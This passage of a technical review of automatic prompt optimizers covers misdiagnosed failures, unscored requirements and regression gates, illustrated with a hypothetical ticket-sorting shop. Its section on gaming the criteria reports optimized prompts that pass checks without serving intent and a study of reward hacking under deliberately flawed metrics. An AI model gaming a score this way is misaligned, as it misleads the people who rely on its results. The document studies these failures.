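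Testing parts of a prompt one at a time can miss the effect of parts that overlap. If rule 1 and the lamp example both teach the model to recognize refund requests, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both makes the model mishandle many tickets. The shop should test removing such parts together as well as separately.

Rare rules also need their own test items, because a random sample contains few tickets they apply to. Removing rule 2 would have an obvious effect on a set of 40 tickets that all report unknown charges.

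For longer prompts, a program can search through combinations of requirements to include or omit. Twenty requirements give over a million combinations, so Yang, Shi and colleagues used a statistical search that tries a small number and concentrates on promising ones. The resulting prompts were 41% to 45% shorter, according to their summary of the results, and average accuracy rose by 3.8 points.

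The gains were 8.7 points for product descriptions but only 0.7 for travel advice. The search had a separate check for every requirement, including those it switched off, which few teams have. With only an overall score, the search could easily switch off rule 2.

### Local edits and full rewrites

Once a team knows which parts of a prompt matter, it can ask the rewriter to change only the others. In *Local Prompt Optimization*, Jain and Chowdhary (2025) added a step that limits edits in this way to three existing optimizers. The rewriter first marks the words that need to change, in passages of at most five words each, and then edits those. The rewriter was GPT-4o and the target was GPT-3.5-turbo, both of which are now old.

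Compared with full rewrites by the same optimizers, local edits raised accuracy by about 1.5 points on two sets of maths problems and 2.3 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These gains probably have little to do with preserving details, because every search started from "Let's think step by step", which contains almost no details. In one example, edits that were meant to be local replaced nearly the whole sentence.

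Their last test is closer to the shop's situation. It used a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, written by experts at Microsoft, for choosing which tool should handle a user's request. Local edits scored 6 points higher than full rewrites. This is one of the few direct comparisons on a long, carefully developed prompt. But Jain and Chowdhary don't report how the original prompt scored, so full rewriting may have damaged it or may have improved it less than local editing did.

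They also claim that local editing prevents losses in the categories it does not touch, but they give no separate results for those categories. The target model reads the whole prompt, so a new sentence about invoices can affect how it sorts refunds. Their rewriter also writes out the full prompt again after marking the changes, so it could alter other lines by accident. Editing tools do not reliably prevent this. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, all four models tested with tools preserved less of the documents than they did without them, partly because they often wrote out whole files instead of making targeted changes.

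Ordinary code can enforce the limit. The shop could divide its prompt into named sections, send the whole prompt to the rewriter for context, and accept a replacement for only one section. The code would then insert the new section and copy the others unchanged, including rule 2 and the exact form of the JSON reply.

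## Wrong diagnoses and harmful additions

Rewriters can also lower accuracy by adding instructions. An optimizer such as GEPA gives its rewriter some failures, and the rewriter infers their cause and writes a rule to prevent them. If the diagnosis is wrong, the rule won't fix the failures and may cause new ones.

Suppose the target model keeps sending reports of unrecognised charges to the billing team. If the prompt has no rule about them, adding one should help. If the prompt already has one and the model overlooks it, a second may change nothing. *PRECEPT* (2026), a system that maintains written security guidance for coding agents, distinguishes between failures caused by missing, unread, misapplied and overly strict guidance. Missing guidance calls for a new rule, but guidance that the agent never opened has to move to where the agent will find it.

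### An answer before the working

*Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GEPA missed the real cause of failure. The researchers started from GEPA's official prompt for the GSM8K school maths problems. It asks for a JSON object with two fields, first `final_answer` and then `solution_pad`, which holds the working. The target model, Qwen3-4B, writes from left to right, and the researchers had turned off its separate reasoning mode, so it had to give its answer before doing any working.

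With this prompt, the model solved 23.81% of the 1,319 test problems. With the two fields swapped, it solved 85.59%.

This cause is hard to see from the model's wrong answers. In the paper's illustration, the model has to count the apples in two bags of three. It answers 8 and then writes "2 x 3 = 8" as its working, which looks like bad arithmetic to a rewriter.

GEPA ran for ten rounds with Qwen3-8B as the rewriter, and every new prompt kept the fields in the wrong order. The prompt with the best validation score included instructions to verify all calculations, double the distance for a round trip and apply discounts one after another. It also contained figures from particular problems, a sign of the overfitting described earlier. Most of the advice was sound, but the model wrote its answer before it could apply it.

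Accuracy rose from 26% to 38% on the 50 validation problems but fell from 23.81% to 13.50% on the test set. Lucky selection is not enough to explain the discrepancy, because a prompt that is right 13.5% of the time would almost never score 38% on 50 random problems. The paper offers no other explanation, so the size of the fall is doubtful. With GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter, GEPA's prompt scored 23.43%, almost the same as the original prompt. The misdiagnosis is better established, since neither rewriter ever identified the field order as a cause.

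### Testing rival explanations

Liu, Xia and colleagues propose a remedy called VISTA, which separates diagnosis from rewriting. In each round, one model call reads the failures and proposes three possible causes, each with a label such as "reasoning strategy". For each cause, another call writes a version of the prompt that should fix only that problem. VISTA runs all three versions on the same eight training problems, $M$, and calculates how much each version $\pi_i$ gains over the current prompt $\pi$:

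$$\Delta_i = \text{acc}(\pi_i, M) - \text{acc}(\pi, M)$$

If any version improves, VISTA tests the best one on the validation set and can add it, with its label, to a pool like GEPA's. About one round in five is a random restart, in which VISTA starts with a blank prompt and builds a new one from the target model's output, so a defect in the original prompt does not carry over.

In the first round, correcting the field order gained six of the eight problems, and changes based on the other two explanations gained none. In the third round, eight problems were barely enough to tell the right explanation from a wrong one. The corrected order gained two problems and advice about reasoning gained one, but the same two prompts scored 86% and 34% on the 50 validation problems.

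VISTA's final prompt scored 87.57% on the test set. However, the researchers gave VISTA a large hint. Its labels come from a list of seven categories they wrote, and the first category describes an output format that asks for the answer before the reasoning. Only about a tenth of the hypotheses are made without the list. The table shows the results when the researchers removed parts of the method.

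| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| VISTA | 87.57 |
| No restarts | 86.81 |
| No restarts, every hypothesis from the list | 85.60 |
| No restarts, one hypothesis per round | 75.97 |
| No restarts, no list | 22.97 |

The restarts added less than a point. Without the list, VISTA still tested three explanations per round, but accuracy stayed near its starting level, presumably because the right explanation was not among them. Testing can identify the right explanation only if it has been proposed. OpenAI's published instructions for rewriters also call for reasoning before conclusions, so a simple prompt improver that followed them might have repaired this prompt without reading any failures.

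### How far the case generalizes

The researchers repeated the comparison with a corrected prompt and with a minimal one whose JSON contained only the answer. They also used the AIME 2025 competition problems, with GPT-4.1 mini as the target model.

| Task and original prompt | Original | GEPA | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answer first | 23.81 | 13.50 | 87.57 |
| GSM8K, working first | 85.59 | 86.53 | 87.34 |
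| GSM8K, answer only | 20.67 | 21.68 | 85.67 |
| AIME, answer first | 38.67 | 44.00 | 46.00 |
| AIME, working first | 40.00 | 39.33 | 46.67 |
| AIME, answer only | 40.00 | 42.00 | 44.00 |

On GSM8K, VISTA has a large advantage only when the prompt leaves no room for reasoning before the answer, which is the defect its list describes. With the corrected prompt, all three scores are within two points. On AIME, the field order made little difference, and GEPA improved the answer-first prompt by more than five points. The AIME scores come from 30 problems with five attempts each, so GEPA's one loss there is a difference of a single answer. Every experiment used only one random seed.

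Tests of one kind of defect can't establish how often rewriters misjudge a cause, but an older study suggests that the problem is wider, at least for the models of its time. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 revise prompts for Llama 2 70B after reading either real or invented errors. On three of four tasks, the revised prompts did about equally well whether the errors were real or invented. From the second step on, more than half of GPT-4's criticism repeated points it had already made about the same prompt. It sometimes complained that the prompt didn't explain that "a" and "an" count as one object, even though the prompt already did.

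Some revisions made in response to the criticism added useful content, but in wording that did not suit the target model. When Ma, Wang and colleagues tried many rewordings of the prompts from the first two steps, the best usually beat every rewording they tried of the original prompt.

### Whether written criticism works like a gradient

ProTeGi and TextGrad call their written criticism a gradient, by analogy with the training of neural networks. If $\theta$ stands for a network's parameters, $\hat y$ for the output, $L$ for the error and $\alpha$ for the step size, one step of training is

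$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y}$$

In the text version, $\theta$ is the prompt. The first of TextGrad's three calls criticizes the answers and corresponds to $\partial L/\partial \hat y$. The second criticizes the prompt and corresponds to $\partial L/\partial \theta$. The third rewrites the prompt and corresponds to the step itself.

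If feedback on a prompt worked like a gradient, false feedback would push the prompt in the wrong direction. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), arithmetic with made-up operations, and puzzles about who is telling the truth (Web of Lies). Each run had 30 training problems. In some runs the feedback presented a false answer as correct, and in others it didn't say what the correct answer was.

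| Change to the method | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| False answers in the feedback | No significant drop on any task |
| No correct answers in the feedback | Significant drop only on Web of Lies, without validation |
| One rewriting call instead of three | Significant drop only on Web of Lies, without validation |

The runs without validation, which adopted every new prompt, are the stronger evidence. There were 30 for each setting, enough to detect a large drop about 79% of the time. With validation there were only five, which would detect such a drop 12% of the time, so finding no drop there is very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

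Longer training did not behave like gradient descent either. Accuracy on the training problems was about the same after ten passes as after one. Training on false answers throughout did not teach the model to give them.

Melcer and colleagues conclude that the method often improves prompts, but that the comparison to gradients does not explain how. They think the rewriter mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short enough to finish, and rarely learns anything from a particular question. This would explain why false answers did little harm. It also fits Chen's finding that DCPS, which uses no criticism, achieved most of GEPA's gains.

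The examples still had some value. Asking for a better prompt without showing any examples helped on the science questions and the arithmetic, but the full method helped more on arithmetic. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning did not help on any task. All of these results come from one model and vary a lot between runs.

A later study, *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that it does matter which answers the rewriter reads. The study used GPT-4o to revise prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows accuracy on school maths, yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and counting objects.

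| Source of the criticism | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Correct and wrong answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Wrong answers only | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Wrong answers only, with a check for regressions | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

In the check in the last row, STEVE accepts a new prompt only if its gain in accuracy on hard items is more than 1.5 times its loss in accuracy on 20 items that the original prompt got right. This factor grows with each step.

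The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Melcer and colleagues falsified the correct answers, but their rewriter still read the target model's real replies, including those where it stopped too early. Xu and colleagues removed the failed replies in the second row. Failures may help mainly by showing how the target model generally behaves, even when the rewriter misidentifies why a particular answer was wrong. The studies also used different target models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is very old.

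### A false rule that raised the score

Melcer and colleagues traced one of their best prompts for Web of Lies puzzles back to an error. The prompt stated that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", but sometimes the statements don't determine whether a person is lying, and the correct answer is "unknown". The researchers tested the prompt's eight sections one by one, and the section with this false rule had a clear effect on accuracy.

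In this run, a language model critiqued the answers without seeing the correct ones. The target model had answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle. The critic wrongly replied that all three were telling the truth, although the status of one could not be determined. The next call turned this into a general claim about the puzzles, and the rewriter added the claim to the prompt.

The rule raised the score because "unknown" is rarely correct and the model used it too often. When the feedback contained the real answers, the rewriter usually wrote more accurate advice, such as to try several approaches before answering "unknown". The model often followed this advice only partly and still answered "unknown", so the advice scored lower than the rule.

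The shop could end up with a similar rule. Suppose the target model puts 15 of 100 tickets in `other` and is right about four of them. A rule against choosing `other` makes the model get those four wrong, but if it then sorts eight of the remaining 11 correctly, accuracy rises by four points. Every ticket that belongs in `other` now goes to the wrong team. The higher score doesn't show that the rewriter's explanation is correct.

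### Which edits go with gains and losses

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for kinds of edit that tend to help or harm. They collected 2,095 revisions from DSPy runs with five models on 11 datasets. GPT-4o rated each prompt before and after revision on 12 features, such as clarity and the amount of extraneous material. The researchers compared the change in accuracy between revisions that increased a feature and those that did not.

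A simple comparison would be misleading if optimizers add certain instructions mainly to prompts that are already doing badly. Gong and Wen therefore weighted each revision by

$$w = \frac{\Pr(T)}{\Pr(T \mid X)}$$

$T$ indicates whether the revision increased the feature, and $X$ describes the situation before the revision, including the prompt's length, number of examples and room for improvement. A revision gets more weight if it was unusual for a prompt in that state.

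With 12 features and five groups of tasks, there were 60 comparisons, and about three would look significant by chance. Eleven did, but only two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. On sequential tasks, revisions that added extraneous material were associated with a drop in accuracy of 6.0 percentage points, and those that added instructions for the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2 points.

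Both results come from a single dataset, in which the model must join the last letters of several words. The finding about extraneous material is also weakly supported. Gong and Wen use word count as a rough check on the rating of such material, but longer prompts were associated with higher accuracy on sequential tasks (+0.097). The association was weaker but still positive in 17,708 revisions from TextGrad and GEPA, to which they did not apply the weighting. The self-monitoring result has better support, because words about reasoning were associated with gains on sequential tasks in both collections.

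The paper also links complicated additions to losses in mathematics, but none of the maths results among the 60 remained statistically significant after the correction, so these claims are exploratory. Average accuracy on the maths tasks started at 97%, so it could rise by only about three points but could fall much further. Across all tasks, room for improvement predicted gains only weakly, but that does not rule out a ceiling effect in mathematics.

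A separate set of 15 tests looked at inserted phrases. In mathematics, general instructions such as "make sure to" were associated with a loss of about ten points in accuracy, which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the loss came from one dataset, MultiArith, and Gong and Wen point out that optimizers may add such phrases when a prompt is already performing poorly.

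One of their side experiments shows why such associations don't reliably predict the effect of an edit. Phrases about step-by-step reasoning were associated with slightly lower maths accuracy, but not significantly. Yet accuracy on 25 GSM8K problems rose from 28% to 60% when the researchers added a clear step-by-step instruction and an answer marker to the prompt. The test was tiny and used one small model, but it measured the effect of changing the prompt.

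### Testing one added rule at a time

A new rule depends on a hypothesis about why the target model failed, and a rewriter can make a wrong hypothesis sound convincing. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) describes an agent that noticed 4% of a model's outputs were cut off and trained the model to write shorter ones, after which accuracy fell. The system now states an uncertain cause as a hypothesis that a test could refute. If the suspected cause is something like the length limit or the prompt's format, the system removes it and reruns the failed examples before any training. Success on those examples supports the hypothesis but does not prove that the suspected cause is the only one.

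The shop can test an added rule in the same way. Suppose the rewriter's diagnosis is that the target model confuses fraud with billing errors, and it adds a definition of fraud, a reminder to read carefully and a new example. If accuracy rises, the example may have caused the improvement even though the definition made accuracy worse. The shop should add each one separately to the original prompt and run each version on the failed tickets and on tickets that the original prompt sorted correctly. As with removing parts, it should then test together all the additions it wants to keep.

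Collecting more failures before writing rules is useful but does not replace this test. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) has a model sort all failures into categories, drop any category that occurs in only one problem, and write advice for the most common ones. With GPT-4.1 mini, the method averaged 69.08% on six benchmarks, against 67.71% for GEPA and 66.12% for the original prompt. But a model still decides what each error was, and the method adds all the advice at once, so the average cannot show which parts helped.

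Rewriters seem to do best when the cause of an error is visible in the replies. In Giummarra and colleagues' test with a DeepSeek model, GEPA raised the share of exactly correct answers on competition maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to put only the answer in the box and to give exact values instead of decimals. It is much easier to see what needs fixing when a reply gives a decimal instead of an exact value than when it contains a wrong sum written to fit an earlier answer. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) reports a similar pattern, also only as an association. Some of the largest gains on HotpotQA followed diagnoses of concrete errors, such as copying the wrong span of text.

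Sometimes the fault is outside the prompt. In the shop, the program might cut off long tickets before the part where the customer mentions the unknown charge, and adding a rule about fraud would not fix that. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, replays failures where feasible, changing the model, the prompt and the tools independently. If this does not isolate the cause, the system can record it as unknown.

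## Requirements the score does not measure

Most prompts state several requirements, but a metric often scores only one. The ticket prompt requires the right category, an exact JSON format and no other text. If the shop's scorer accepts a correct category name anywhere in the reply, an optimizer will keep a rewrite that improves category accuracy but breaks the JSON.

Suppose a prompt states $k$ requirements, and let $c_j(P)$ be the share of outputs that meet requirement $j$ under prompt $P$. If the metric covers only the first, the optimizer looks for the prompt with the highest $c_1(P)$. The shop has a harder problem. With $P_0$ as the original prompt, it wants

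$$\max_{P}\; c_1(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j(P) \ge c_j(P_0)\;\text{ for } j = 2,\dots,k$$

An ordinary search does not enforce the requirements on the right. The model may still meet them, because a rewrite can leave them unaffected or even make them easier to meet. Experiments are needed to measure how much compliance declines in practice.

### Three optimizers and four unscored requirements

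*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs and checked every requirement with ordinary code. The tasks were HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage that does not always contain the answer) and IFEval (instructions that code can check, such as a word limit).

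For the two question-answering tasks, the original prompt was a short task description followed by these requirements:

| Requirement | Instruction | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Reply with one JSON object and nothing else | The whole reply parses and has exactly the right fields |
| Citation (HotpotQA only) | List the titles of the supporting paragraphs | Every title is in the input, and answerable questions have at least one |
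| Abstention | Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the context lacks the information | Unanswerable questions get that answer |
| Length | Keep the answer to 20 words | Word count |

The optimizers received only the exact-match score, the share of answers identical to the reference. Their training and validation questions were all answerable, so the search could not test whether the abstention rule still worked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrote the prompts for the target model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each optimizer ran three times per task, with at most 500 calls to the target model per run. Replies to the question-answering prompts were limited to 200 tokens.

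The scorer took the first JSON object anywhere in the reply. If there was none, it counted the answer as wrong and every content requirement (citation, abstention and length) as violated. For each requirement, Han and Kim calculated the net regression rate, which is new violations minus repairs, as a share of all test items.

The HotpotQA results below are averages of three runs, with net regression in percentage points.

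| HotpotQA, 200-token limit | Original | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Citation, net regression | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Abstention, net regression | – | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
| Length, net regression | – | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |

The rate in the abstention row understates the problem because it is calculated over all 450 test questions, and only 150 of them were unanswerable. On those 150, the model abstained 89.3% of the time under the original prompt and 22.2% under MIPROv2's prompts. Running the original prompt twice produced new violations on at most 0.7% of items, so these losses are much larger than the variation between runs.

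The other tasks showed no such damage. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35.0% to between 72% and 78%, and the model correctly abstained slightly more often than before. On IFEval, the original prompt already scored 90.8%, and optimization changed that score by less than a point on average.

### Replies cut off before the answer

The HotpotQA violations rose and fell together from run to run, so Han and Kim looked for a common cause. The new prompts led the model to reason in plain text before writing the JSON object, and the 200-token limit often cut off the reply before the object appeared. The scorer found no JSON in 27.5% of replies under GEPA's prompts, 47.0% under MIPROv2's and 13.9% under TextGrad's, compared with 0.7% under the original. All 1,629 unreadable replies in the question-answering runs were exactly 200 tokens long.

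Each cut-off reply counted as a violation of every content requirement that applied to the question. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from replies without readable JSON. On questions where the scorer could read the replies to both prompts, net regression was at most one point for every content requirement.

That comparison leaves out the questions on which the model reasoned longest, so a rerun with a higher limit is better evidence. When Han and Kim reran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens, every reply finished and contained readable JSON.

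| HotpotQA, 1,024-token limit | Original | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Citation, net regression | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Abstention, net regression | – | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Length, net regression | – | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Replies that reason before the JSON | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

The content losses almost disappeared, and citations were slightly better than with the original prompt. MIPROv2 also went from the lowest exact-match score to the highest, so a team comparing optimizers under the tight limit would have chosen a different one.

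Even with the higher limit, many replies still broke the output contract by putting a paragraph of reasoning before the object. Replies were also longer, with a 90th percentile of 85 tokens under the original prompt and between 235 and 355 under the new ones.

Which prompt is better therefore depends on the program that reads the replies. Replies to the original prompt also rarely passed the strict format check, because the model usually wrapped its JSON in code-block marks. A program that accepts only bare JSON would have rejected 90% of the original prompt's HotpotQA replies and accepted more of the new prompts' replies, even with the 200-token limit. A program that strips code-block marks could have read most of the original prompt's replies, and the new prompts are worse for that program. A program that finds the JSON object anywhere in the text gets the full gain in accuracy from the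 new prompts if the token limit is high enough.

A developer comparing the old and new prompts would probably have missed the problem, because the phrase "nothing else" was still there. Han and Kim looked for a key phrase from each requirement in each optimized question-answering prompt and found it in 61 of 63 cases, but regressions occurred in 27 of those 61. Their check could not show whether new text elsewhere in the prompt weakened or contradicted the instruction.

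### Why the optimizers favoured reasoning

Putting the reasoning before the JSON probably raised accuracy for the same reason that putting the working before the answer did on GSM8K, although Han and Kim did not test it separately. Some of the gain may also come from shorter answers, since exact match gives no credit for a correct answer with extra words.

Researchers disagree about how much requiring JSON lowers accuracy, even for the same model. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of hard competition mathematics problems with free step-by-step reasoning, but only 52.5% when it had to put its analysis into a detailed JSON form, largely because replies hit the length limit. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when the limit was high enough for every reply to finish. But in *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found no loss for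 Claude Haiku 4.5 on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, while the open models they tested lost accuracy on average. The many fields in Fan's form may explain much of the difference. GPT-4o-mini did significantly worse with that form than when it had to produce valid JSON without any particular fields.

Both studies recommend letting the model reason first and format the result afterwards. In Fan's test, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss. Lee and colleagues did this with either a second call that reformats the answer or the model's separate reasoning mode. Either way, the program can receive a clean JSON object, so the shop could benefit from reasoning without changing its parser.

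Forcing the format through the model's interface is less dependable. It did not hurt Haiku's performance in Lee and colleagues' tests, but when Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, the model skipped the reasoning and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

### Two gates and why they failed

Han and Kim also tested two gates. Their preregistered criterion required a gate to cut new violations by at least half and lower exact match by no more than one point. Neither gate met both conditions in any of the question-answering setups.

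After the search, the selection gate tested each run's three best candidates on the validation questions and 50 unanswerable ones, and rejected those with a net regression on any unscored requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimized candidates and returned the original prompt every time, so violations went back to the noise floor but the whole accuracy gain was lost. On SQuAD 2.0 it kept a new prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match was between 49.7% and 61.2%, well below the result without a gate.

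Part of the problem was that the gate allowed no net regression, so one changed item could cause it to reject a candidate. In three HotpotQA runs, even the original prompt failed when the gate tested it again as a candidate. The gate also used the 200-token limit, so it rejected prompts largely for a fault that a higher limit would have removed.

The second gate worked inside the search. Let $\mu$ be the exact-match score for an item and let $v_j$ be 1 if the output meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it does not. The optimizer then maximizes the average of

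$$s = \mu \prod_j v_j$$

over the requirements that apply, so one violation makes the whole item worth nothing. The rewriter also receives a description of the violation.

| HotpotQA, 200-token limit | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, no gate | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match, gate in the search | 47.4% | 18.6% | 37.7% |
| Strictly valid JSON, no gate | 19.2% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
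| Strictly valid JSON, gate in the search | 73.7% | 9.5% | 78.4% |

With GEPA and TextGrad, this gate greatly improved the format but lowered exact match by 6 and 14 points. New violations fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement, and by less than half for most requirements. One TextGrad run removed over 90% of new violations and gained 1.7 points of exact match, but its confidence interval included a loss of 1.3 points, just outside the margin.

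MIPROv2 returned the original prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs. Answers from the original prompt broke the strict format on more than 90% of items, so its score under the gate started near zero. Han and Kim did not find out why MIPROv2 adopted none of its candidates. A team could avoid this low starting score by revising the original prompt before the search so that its answers follow the format.

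These gates were simple, and their failure doesn't rule out better ones. The study was also limited to one target model and at most ten prompts per run. The researchers estimate that it could have missed net regressions smaller than about 15 points.

### Gaming the criteria

An optimizer can also meet the scored requirement in a way that nobody wanted. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, call this prompt hacking. They took 148 IFEval prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts and had GPT-5 rewrite each one, using either TextGrad or PrefPO, which has a model compare the outputs of two prompts and then rewrites the prompt with the worse output.

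One original prompt asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's version required exactly 65. Another asked for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a fixed sentence at the end. TextGrad turned it into 4,002 characters of rules that ban quotation marks, apostrophes and contractions from the poem. The new prompt passed the test every time, but the poem can no longer contain ordinary dialogue.

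| | Original | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO, told to change little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that passed all 20 attempts | – | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| Length, as a multiple of the original | 1 | 14.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Prompts flagged for gaming the criteria | 12.8% | 85.8% | 37.2% | 31% |

GPT-4.1 flagged the prompts, and no human checked its flags. It flagged one in eight of the untouched prompts, including one only because it asked for a reply in English. It also counts any limit tighter than the task's as gaming, such as 150 words where the task allows 200, although that margin can be sensible when a model counts words badly. The absolute rates are therefore doubtful, but the gap between TextGrad and the untouched prompts is so large that these borderline cases probably don't explain it.

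On BIG-Bench Hard, 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, compared with 1.4% for PrefPO. The repetition may not be a defect, because MIPROv2 adds worked examples that share a layout. The two methods averaged almost the same accuracy, 87.3% and 87.5%. Repetition and length still make a prompt harder to maintain, and a longer prompt usually costs more to run.

A flawed metric can make gaming much more harmful. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks they had built with deliberate flaws. In one, the target model had to link words into a chain and then list possible weaknesses in its answer. A judge model scored the chain after reading the whole reply, so a reply that admitted no weaknesses tended to score higher. In another task, half the exam questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the metric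 rewarded that answer.

GEPA generally raised the flawed score while lowering a second score that measured what the researchers wanted. Prompts that often produced the unwanted behaviour usually described it in plain words. When another model deleted those descriptions, the flawed score fell and the second score rose.

In most of these runs, the rewriter was explicitly told to look for such tricks, so the results don't show how often an ordinary search would find one. Still, an optimized prompt is worth checking for instructions that raise the score without improving the output. In the shop, a judge that rates draft replies to refund requests might give higher scores to replies that promise the money immediately. A new line such as "always confirm that the refund is on its way" would then raise the score, and the refund team would have to catch every promise it had not approved.

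### A classifier that stops finding cases

Average accuracy can conceal the loss of a rare category. Let $\pi$ be the share of items that belong to it. Sensitivity is the share of those items that the model finds, and specificity is the share of all other items that it correctly leaves out. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

If $\pi$ is 3%, a classifier that always answers "no" has a sensitivity of zero and an accuracy of 97%.

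Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital saw nearly this result in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. They ran an optimizer called Pythia on 400 clinical notes, half for development and half for validation. Llama 3.1 70B classified each note by whether it recorded a given symptom. Pythia started from the symptom's name alone and revised the prompt over seven iterations. The table gives F1 scores on the validation notes.

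| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, iteration 1 | F1, iteration 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog after Covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 0 and 1. At the third and sixth iterations, the prompt detected no cases, while accuracy was between 95% and 97%. The researchers say the damage was worse for rarer symptoms. That fits the swings in sensitivity, but the F1 score for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, fell much further than the score for chest pain.

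In the paper's account, the collapse happened because Pythia had target levels for both sensitivity and specificity, and each correction toward one overshot and damaged the other. The group's own summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), instead attributes the collapse to a system that raised its scores by becoming more conservative. Pythia compared prompts by F1, which is zero when a prompt finds no cases, so it was not optimizing accuracy. But anyone who judged the result by accuracy alone would have missed the failure. Having only about six validation notes that recorded brain fog probably made the swings worse, since each one moved sensitivity by 17 points.

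Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an agent that redirected the search whenever it stalled. This raised the brain fog score on the development notes to 0.47, but the score on the validation notes was zero. The second was to let all seven iterations finish and then choose the prompt with the best development score. For all three symptoms, that was the prompt from the first iteration, so the collapse was avoided. But this method also excluded a brain fog prompt that scored 0.44 on the validation notes, though with so few cases that score may have been luck.

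### What to measure beside the target score

Adding every requirement to the metric can leave the rewriter with vague advice. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) used TextGrad to optimize prompts for a model that rates summaries on four qualities. In six of the eight setups that handled all four in one prompt, optimization never beat the original instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5". When a single call gave feedback on all four qualities, the feedback's specificity rating fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10.

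Optimizing a separate prompt for each quality worked better, raising the average correlation with human ratings from 0.274 to 0.305. But when the researchers combined the best separate instructions in one prompt, the correlation was only 0.220. These are small differences on one set of summaries, and the tests used a small target model, Qwen3-8B.

Requirements that code can check are easier to add to the score. GEPA's JSON, for example, improved under Han and Kim's second gate. Other requirements need to be measured separately.

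How much an unscored loss matters often depends on how a team runs the prompt. The best-established loss is the change in output form, which Han and Kim saw at both length limits. It causes failures only if the program that reads the output cannot read the new form. The HotpotQA losses in citation, abstention and answer length came almost entirely from the 200-token limit. No study here proves that optimization generally damages unscored content requirements. Gaming and the collapse of rare categories happen, but the evidence is too narrow to say how often.

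The following measurements would have exposed most of these problems:

| Measurement | Problem it exposes |
|---|---|
| Share of replies that the production parser accepts | Reasoning or other text around the JSON |
| Share of replies that reach the length limit | Answers cut off before they appear |
| Each requirement separately, on readable replies only | Whether a loss is in the content or only in the form |
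| Results on items with no valid answer | A lost habit of abstaining |
| Sensitivity for each rare category | A category that the model no longer finds |
| New restrictions in the text of the prompt | Limits that help only the scorer |

The shop should take these measurements for both prompts, using its production parser and length limit. Otherwise it may reject a good prompt because the test cut off the model's replies.

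## Chains of prompts and changes of model

Even thorough testing of the ticket shop's sorting prompt can miss two problems. A second prompt drafts replies to the refund requests that the sorting prompt finds, so rewriting one could worsen the other's results. Both prompts also run on a model that the provider will eventually retire, and a prompt tuned on that model could do worse on the next.

### Two prompts in every combination

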